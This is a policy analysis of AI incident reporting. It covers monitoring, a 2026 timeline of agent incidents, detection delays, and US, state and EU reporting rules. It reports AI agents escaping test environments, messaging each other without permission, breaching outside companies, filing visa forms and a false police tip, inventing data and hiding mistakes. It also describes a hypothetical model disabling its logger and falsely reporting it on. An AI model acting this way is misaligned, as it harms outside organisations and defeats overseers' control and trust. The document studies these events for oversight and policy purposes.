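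In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company advises organisations to check an agent's account of its own actions against logs from the systems it acted on. He also observes that the agencies list four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but omit the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent works through.

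**Monitors.** The agencies recommend watching those four layers, partly in real time, and planting canaries, traps that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have both people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors. Anthropic's experience supports this advice. After its incidents, the company tested whether its newer monitors would have caught them. The monitors that block actions as they happen did so reliably. But monitors that read an agent's reasoning afterwards can repeat the agent's mistakes, and these missed the most serious case because they relied on the agent's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

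The agencies also recommend channels for people to report problems, and independent auditors to assess the company's controls and monitoring. A warning helps only if it reaches somebody who can stop the work. In a letter to Anthropic, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that in late May an internal team at OpenAI saw agents communicating without permission, but nobody alerted senior staff to its significance. In Anthropic's training programme, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed training environments stayed in use for too long. A company could require a second person to approve each dismissal and record the reason.

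After an incident, the company should preserve the model's weights, the test environment, the logs and any actions that its controls rejected, as far as investigators need them. Rerunning the same job may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. MeriTalk reports from the same workshop that the need to keep these records can conflict with the need to protect sensitive information about customers or staff. Restricting who may open the records would ease this conflict better than deleting them early.

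**Severity.** The agencies recommend scoring how serious an incident is. In late May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, but staff could see no harm. A score based only on visible damage would have understated how serious this was, while one that also counted which safeguard had failed would have ranked it near the top, because the agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them.

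### The incidents disclosed in 2026

These dates come from the companies, the organisations affected and news reports. A dash marks a detail missing from those accounts.

| Case | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, when Hugging Face already knew of the attack | From about 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
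| OpenAI: earlier probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | Partly by 26 August | By mid-September | – | Partly on 26 August; more in September | An independent researcher found the wider activity |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | June | – | September | September | – | – |
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | – | – | September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | 23–30 July | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
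| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | – | – | – | A government body ran the test | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 | – | 8 October | 8 October | By 10 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini breached three companies | May | – | – | – | About September | – |
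| Meta: real systems hacked in testing | – | – | – | – | By 26 August | – |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software service, and the agents turned the service into a message board, according to Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face* (2026). Agents reached the open internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed. A monitoring tool flagged further activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue, CyberScoop reports. The service failed on 4 July. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the route the agents had used and later rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July. The security team treated the episode as a fault in one service. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not understand at the time what the message board and internet access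 meant for its control of the agents.

The attack began two days later and lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on the last day. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware that the agents were its own. Four days later OpenAI asked for help in cancelling some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI realised only then that its agents were responsible. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites a person who said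 this contact began when the company learned of the breach.

OpenAI conceded in its 26 August report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that day's event. Researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI's report had described, although they found no evidence that it led to a breach (The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*).

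Anthropic found most of its own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. On 23 July it began searching about 141,000 records of hacking exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. A week later it announced that Claude models had breached three organisations, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports. One of the models had published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

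Anthropic's search missed a group of records. The company came across them in August while preparing material for METR, a research organisation that had agreed to review the incidents, and found a fourth breach, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the first four. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

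Anthropic then looked for less serious cases, including tests in which Claude was allowed to use the internet. A model that could not open a practice version of a government form had found the real website and submitted the form there. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), the State Department counted 20 visa applications and processed none of them. Another model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter stopped it before any investigator read it.

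Less is public about the remaining cases. The months for OpenAI's Medicare case and Google's case are consistent with the delays given in the TechRadar opinion piece by a security vendor's executive. Axios reported by 26 August that Meta had acknowledged its models hacked real systems during testing.

### Slow detection and slow reporting

A late notice can mean that the company was slow to detect the event or slow to report it. Hoefer suggests recording separate times for the event, its detection and the notice. Where the accounts give only a month, the ranges in the next table allow for every possible day in that month.

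| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July attack | 11 days | Same day | 11 days |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Anthropic: earliest of the three breaches announced in July | 84–120 days | At most 7 days, to publication | 91–120 days, to publication |
| Anthropic: January breach | 182–242 days | – | – |
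| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | – | – | 84 days |
| Anthropic: visa form, May 2026 | – | – | 130–160 days |
| Anthropic: visa forms, August 2025 | – | – | 403–433 days |
| Google: three companies | – | – | About 120 days, to confirmation |

The visa figures are the least certain. PJ Media dates 19 of the forms to August 2025, citing a State Department official, but Hoefer says only that a model filed the forms "across May and August". If that August was in 2026, the delay was between 38 and 68 days.

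In the two Anthropic cases where the delay can be divided into detection and reporting, detection took up most of it. The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. A deadline of three days from discovery would have reduced the total from 81 days to 75, which is still a poor result. But nine days also seems a long time to tell a police department that a murder tip is false.

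The Hugging Face case involved another kind of delay. Eleven days is quick by comparison, but OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, about 55 days before the company understood what the agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI already had much of the evidence but was slow to understand it, so more logging would not have fixed the problem. Someone with authority over testing needed to hear about each unexplained escape and decide whether testing could continue.

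Evidence can also be deleted during long delays. According to the TechRadar article, organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. A victim that did the same would have had nine days left to save its records when Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police, and six when OpenAI notified Australia. In Google's case, the records would probably already have been deleted. Developers need to keep their own records for much longer. Anthropic could find its January breach only because the transcripts still existed in August. On these figures, a year would be a sensible minimum for records of tests on the most capable models, and developers should not delete anything connected to an open investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research group, recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve.

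### OpenAI's framework for disclosing misalignment

Most of the cases above came to light because an agent affected somebody outside the company, but many faults never affect anyone outside it. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, in which a model's goals or actions diverge from what people intend. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as a way for users to report such behaviour. OpenAI also published six cases from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. Agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. One case concerned notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to itself.

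OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI development should rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. It also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The six cases are useful evidence for outsiders to examine, because they could hardly have found most of these cases on their own. For example, only OpenAI's staff are likely to notice an agent inventing a figure in an internal test.

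The framework is still voluntary, and OpenAI decides which of its own cases to publish. Six cases are weak evidence of how common a fault is unless the company also reports how many runs it searched, how it searched them and what it left out. Anthropic gave such figures for its search of 481 million records, and it is setting up a process for regular disclosures, with criteria for what it reports and when. Totals still depend on who is counting. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts that four companies disclosed between July and October, while its author's own tally of reports and documented instances exceeds 80.

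### Could the companies have found these faults sooner?

Companies can evidently find many of these faults by searching their records, but before July 2026 they often failed to search thoroughly or to act on what they saw. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that normally protect customers, to measure what their models could do, so the models had fewer restrictions in tests where close monitoring mattered most.

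Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three breaches that Anthropic announced in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it had searched, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. Automated review of every run is therefore worth its cost, at least in tests where a company has reduced a model's safeguards.

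The number of cases that outsiders found first does not measure how many faults companies miss, because outsiders can find only the events that reach them, and companies may have found and fixed many others without publishing them. It is more worrying when companies miss events that did reach outsiders. Researchers linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a store of software packages, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some such incidents only after third parties had made them public. A company does not adequately control its agents' network access if it learns from the news what they did on the internet.

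Outsiders also lack some information about incidents. Hugging Face detected thousands of hostile actions on its servers but could not tell whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI had records of the agents but did not know whom they had attacked. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution so that a victim can trace an agent to its developer. This would have helped Hugging Face warn OpenAI directly, perhaps during the attack.

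An outside review can also miss what its terms exclude. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates left out the warning signs of May and June. Anthropic's later agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it.

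A company may find an incident and still misjudge its cause. In July Anthropic described its breaches as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude had apparently believed the real systems were part of a simulation. After more thorough tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's statements alone, and that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. Disclosing quickly was still right, because the people affected needed to know. But a first report should separate what happened from the company's explanation of why, and leave that explanation open to revision.

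The agencies recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged records. It had little choice but to automate a review of that size, but a model from the same family as the agent may make the same errors, and one of Anthropic's monitors had already accepted an agent's faulty reasoning. Another developer's model could check at least a sample of the records if the companies agreed on how to protect them.

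Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply to Congress suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Nobody can test that claim, but Anthropic confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, which began two days later and found three breaches within a week. Whenever one developer reports a new kind of failure, a regulator could ask the others to search their own records for it by a set date, and to describe what they searched even if they found nothing.

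## What to report, to whom and how soon

US law seems to have let companies decide whether to report most of the events of 2026 to anyone outside. CNA reported on 16 September that developers had no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws require disclosure of some consequences. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. These laws may not cover an agent that escapes its test environment without taking any data.

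### Choices in designing a reporting rule

A reporting rule can help to prevent accidents or to hold companies responsible for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim note that few systems pursue both aims, because the aims often call for opposite designs. A company that voluntarily reports its mistakes to an agency may stop if the agency fines it for them. They therefore suggest that a government may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing lessons and another in which citizens' reports can lead to audits.

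The purpose of reporting affects who should receive the reports. A regulator can order a company to stop a test or repair a product, but the company knows that its report may become evidence against it. A body without such powers may hear about more problems, but it can only give advice. The AI industry already has a limited arrangement of this sort. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to tell each other about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how members use the agreement. Companies should report ongoing dangers to a regulator, because somebody must be able to order a halt. They could report minor faults to a body that cannot punish them.

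People and organizations other than developers also have useful information. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Evidence about AI can be just as scattered. In July, Hugging Face saw the attack while OpenAI held the agents' records. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

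The rule must also specify how close to harm an event has to come before a company has to report it. Wei and Heim place a stage between a weakness and a near miss, in which the weakness could cause harm but nothing has gone wrong yet. The faulty coding agent described earlier reaches that stage when a customer starts a long job. A rule that covers only actual harm produces few reports and requires little judgement, but the regulator learns of a danger only after it has harmed someone.

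Most of the known events of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, so a rule that covered only products on sale would have missed them. Internal use matters too, because a company's own staff may work with a more capable model than its customers do.

A single deadline will be too long for an emergency or too short for a proper investigation. A company can meet a short deadline if the first report only has to give the basic facts and later reports add the cause and the fix. Publishing reports lets customers protect themselves and researchers check the company's account, but it may show attackers a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. A regulator can keep the first report confidential and publish a version once the fix is in place.

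### The rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Its definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), list the same four types of reportable incident as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out the reporting duty, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets out the penalties.

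Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply. The table's last row covers the October guidance from the US agencies.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Required content | Maximum penalty |
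|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | $1 million per violation |
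| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same emergencies | Same as California | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights duties; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Code: dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response and cause | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
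| US federal guidance | Control incident | No legal requirement | No legal deadline | No legal requirement | None |

The two states set a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which both define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. But loss of control becomes reportable once it injures one person. If nobody is hurt, a developer usually has to report it only if the clause on deception applies.

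New York first enacted a broader reporting trigger. That text, published by the New York State Senate, covered several kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An amending bill, also published by the Senate, repealed it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

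The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not define discovery. New York's 72-hour deadline can also start when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. That wording suits cases like OpenAI's, in which staff had much of the evidence weeks before the company understood it.

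Neither state requires the developer to explain the cause, identify the organisations affected or describe a repair. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to. Under the EU Code, a company updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Such updates would matter in a case like Anthropic's, since the company misjudged why the models had kept going when it first described its breaches. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose standard contents for mandatory reports, which voluntary and citizen reports could also follow.

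New York can fill some of these gaps without a new law. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the state's office may consider requiring more information, including what happened after an incident. California's Department of Technology must review three of SB 53's definitions each year, but not the definition of a reportable incident, which the legislature would probably have to change itself.

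Every frontier developer in both states has to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not doing so. For a company just above that threshold, California's maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue as much as $300 million.

Another provision of SB 53 could broaden reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they must follow it. If a company promised in its framework to report every escape from a test environment, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. This resembles enforced self-regulation, except that no agency approves the framework beforehand.

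Both states also let their agencies designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document then breaks state law if it doesn't meet those standards. A voluntary federal protocol could therefore become binding on the companies that choose it.

Reports in both states are exempt from public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports with combined, anonymous information starting on 1 January 2027, and New York's office must start a year later. The agencies can pass individual reports to other parts of government. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who brings the penalty cases, so a developer there cannot assume that the attorney general won't see its report.

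### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier discussion draft. Three of the four triggers for a report require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. An agent that broke out of its test environment would probably count as a loss of control, but defining that term would remove the doubt.

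The bill would let the government collect incident reports but limit its power to act on them. Developers would have to report the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and later regulations could require more. The Under Secretary could not demand documents or testimony. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but only after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which has the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

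The FRONTIER Act would also override the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have one rule, and it would cover more events than the state laws do. But the bill provides no money for the new office, and it would replace state agencies that are already setting up their reporting systems.

CNA describes another federal bill, probably the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Senators are also considering a duty of care, under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask companies for evidence of their precautions. None of these proposals binds developers yet.

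### The task force's demand

In October 2026 the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. Stan reports that its leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action".

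Despite this language, the demand does not seem to create a legal duty. The task force cannot itself fine anyone, and UA.News found no mention of sanctions or of a way to monitor compliance. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. It would have little need to do so if its demand were already binding.

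Companies would still be unwise to ignore it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* notes that Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that another leader, Scott Kupor, pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. These laws could be used against a company that hid a danger or caused harm, but they would be hard to use against one that only reported late, because no federal law sets a deadline.

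The task force agreed at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, to develop protocols for notifying the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is to build the reporting system. By Stan's account, the meeting started a 120-day period, which would end on 12 February 2027. The Accord timetable that the White House announced on 3 December did not include a reporting protocol. Until there is one, a company that wants to comply could reasonably use the agencies' definition of a control incident and New York's 72-hour deadline.

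### Three events under these rules

Applied to real and hypothetical events, the rules give different answers. The table gives the most likely reading of each text.

| Event | California and New York | EU | FRONTIER Act, if passed | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Below the threshold, according to California officials | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably reportable as loss of control | Control incident |
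| Visa forms | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | Arguable |
| Deception seen only in a test | Reportable only if the test was not designed to provoke it and it shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable without serious harm or a breach | Reportable unless the test was designed to provoke it | Control incident if the action was significant and uninstructed |

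California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording mostly supports them, since no account of the breach mentions an injury, or damage close to $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

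The clause on deception is more open to argument. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for deliberate tests may not apply. But the state would also have to find that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents exchanged messages without permission, broke into OpenAI's systems and attacked another company, which comes fairly close to that description. New York's office could read the same words more broadly than California did.

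GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, so the five-day limit under the Code would have expired on 25 July.

The State Department did not process the visa applications, and the agent did not compromise the department's systems, so no trigger based on harm covers the case, even though it prompted the task force's demand. The federal definition of a control incident might cover it, but Anthropic had allowed the model to use the internet in those tests, so a lawyer could dispute whether the model had compromised a limit.

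MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, reports that all 20 applications date from between May and August 2026, which supports the shorter of the two possible delays in disclosing them. Neither state law would have required Anthropic to tell the department at all. Both laws require reports to public authorities, and neither mentions the organisation whose systems an agent has entered or misled.

**A dangerous behaviour seen only in a test.** Suppose a developer asks a model to speed up some software in a closed test environment. The model switches off the program that records its actions, then writes in its summary that the recording is still on. Nobody outside the company is affected.

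If the developer had designed the test to see whether the model would tamper with monitoring, both state laws would exclude the result. If it had been an ordinary programming test, the company would have to decide whether the behaviour showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception makes sense because developers should look for deception, and having to file an urgent report each time they provoked it would discourage them. But the model may be equally dangerous in both cases. California partly deals with this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A regulator could use the same channel to learn how often deliberate tests had provoked deception, and in how many runs.

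### Near misses and the cost of trivial reports

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, which the EU does not require, and a way to share lessons across the industry. Its other recommendations cover tracing agents to their developers, preserving data, protecting companies that report early and following up on repairs.

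The recommendation on near misses would change the rules in California and New York more than the one on testing and internal use. The states' definitions already apply whether or not a model is on sale, and the report form has a question about internal use. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the definitions because they require severe harm or deception that shows catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help companies find such events, but a company could find one and still have no duty to report it unless California also lowered the reporting threshold.

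The argument for reporting near misses is that catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to rely on for lessons. A regulator that waits for deaths will have little evidence to act on before they occur. OpenAI's agents reached the open internet without permission on 26 May. If companies had been required to report such escapes within 72 hours, a report would have been made by 29 May, 41 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff did not understand the significance of what they saw, but someone outside the company could have asked why testing was continuing.

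The main objection to a broad rule is that the regulator would receive too many trivial reports. When Anthropic searched its own records, the first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, but the company identified only four break-ins. A duty to report break-ins would therefore put little burden on companies or the regulator, but if companies had to report everything suspicious, the reports would be too numerous to be useful. The task force's list could lead to this problem because it includes jailbreaks, which users attempt constantly.

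Even a moderate number of reports takes staff to review. Ten thousand reports a year at half an hour each would occupy about three full-time analysts. A government could afford that, but the analysts might still miss the one report that mattered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Companies would bear costs too, and a company that feared missing a deadline might report everything to be safe.

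Reports that are trivial on their own can still be useful together. A single bird strike tells an aviation regulator very little, but thousands of them show which airports and seasons are dangerous. Grouping minor AI faults in the same way would reveal that several developers' agents were losing instructions on long jobs, for example, without requiring an urgent report on each one. The regulator could then set deadlines according to what the agent did and which safeguard failed:

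| Event | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to the regulator and the emergency authority | Whenever important facts change |
| An agent enters or misleads an outside organisation, escapes its test environment or disables a monitor | Within 72 hours to the regulator; immediately to any organisation affected | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report on cause and repair |
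| An agent breaks a limit inside the company without outside effects, or staff stop it in time | In a quarterly list, grouped by cause | Individually, if the regulator asks or the fault returns after a repair |
| A test designed to provoke dangerous behaviour succeeds | In a quarterly summary, with the number of runs | Within 72 hours, if the behaviour also appears outside such tests |

Most of these deadlines already exist. The 24-hour deadline comes from both state laws, the 72-hour deadline from New York, the four-week updates from the EU Code and the quarterly timetable from the states' summaries of internal risk. The main additions are the triggers in the second row and the notice to the organisation affected. GovAI's term "near miss" would cover many events in the second row, although the federal guidance counts an escape as an incident even if it harms nobody.

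The weak point is that the company decides which row an event belongs in, and it has an interest in choosing the third over the second. Clear examples in the rule would make it harder to misclassify events. The visa forms and the false police tip would belong in the second row, because both misled an outside organisation. OpenAI's escape of 26 May would also belong there, whether or not staff could see any harm. The coding agent's deletion of a colleague's folder would go in the quarterly list, unless the engineer found that the agent had done the same to a customer.

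## Why a company would report or stay silent

Even when the law sets a reporting deadline, the regulator hears about most internal faults only if the company chooses to report them. Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI agent has misled an outside organisation, and nobody there has noticed. The company can tell the regulator, or it can fix the fault quietly. Some managers will report because the law requires it or because they think it is right. A reporting scheme also has to work on managers who aren't moved by either reason, so economists start from a company that considers only money.

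Reporting has a fairly certain cost: the penalty that follows a report, plus the damage from publicity, such as lost customers and lawsuits. Silence costs nothing unless somebody discovers the fault. If that happens, the company pays the full penalty and suffers the damage from exposure. It gains by reporting when:

penalty after a report + damage from publicity < chance of discovery × (penalty if exposed + damage if exposed)

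The right-hand side is an expected cost, meaning the average cost over many similar cases. For example, a 20% chance of losing $6 million has an expected cost of $1.2 million.

### A smaller penalty for companies that report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, concluded that a company that reports its own violation should pay the expected penalty for staying silent. Their analysis leaves out publicity. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty after a report is $200,000, or slightly less to make reporting the better choice. A company deciding whether to break the rule still faces an expected cost of about $200,000, so the discount doesn't make violations more attractive.

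The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to look for companies that report themselves. Imagine an agency that oversees 1,000 plants, 300 of which break a rule. It inspects 20% of the plants each year at $10,000 per inspection and fines violators $1 million. Without self-reports, it makes 200 inspections and catches about 60 violators, who pay $60 million in total. If it lowers the fine to $200,000 for violators that report themselves, all 300 do so and pay the same total. The agency then inspects 20% of the remaining 700 plants, which takes 140 inspections and saves $600,000. It also learns of all 300 violations instead of about 60.

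The economist Arun Malik, writing independently in 1993 about pollution control, also found that self-reports could achieve the same compliance at a lower cost.

Paperwork uses up part of the saving. The agency in the example now collects 300 payments instead of 60, so it loses money overall if each extra payment costs more than $2,500 to process. Kaplow and Shavell accept that for minor violations it may be better not to ask for individual reports, which supports putting small AI faults in a quarterly list. The agency must also keep enough inspectors to make its threat believable, even if every violator reports.

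A company might admit a small fault to draw attention away from a large one. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) raises this concern, and *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) reports that the violations companies disclosed under a US federal policy were typically minor. Kaplow and Shavell propose checking companies more often the less they admit. Suppose the maximum penalty is $10 million, and the regulator charges $2 million for a serious fault that a company reports and $0.5 million for a minor one. The regulator should then check 20% of the companies that report nothing, about 16% of those that report a minor fault and none of those that report a serious one. A company that disguised a serious fault as a minor one would pay $0.5 million at once and face a 16% chance of paying another $9.5 million, so on average it would pay about $2 million, the same as if it had reported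 the serious fault.

An AI regulator couldn't follow this advice completely, because it would need to examine a serious fault to check the repair, even if the company had fully disclosed the fault. But it could follow the other half of the advice and treat a company's failure to ever report anything as a reason to inspect it.

*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) adds prompt cleanup to the benefits of self-reporting. A polluter that has reported no longer needs to hide the problem and can clean up at once, while one that stays silent cleans up only when the authorities catch it. If the chance of discovery is 20%, four out of five silent polluters never clean up.

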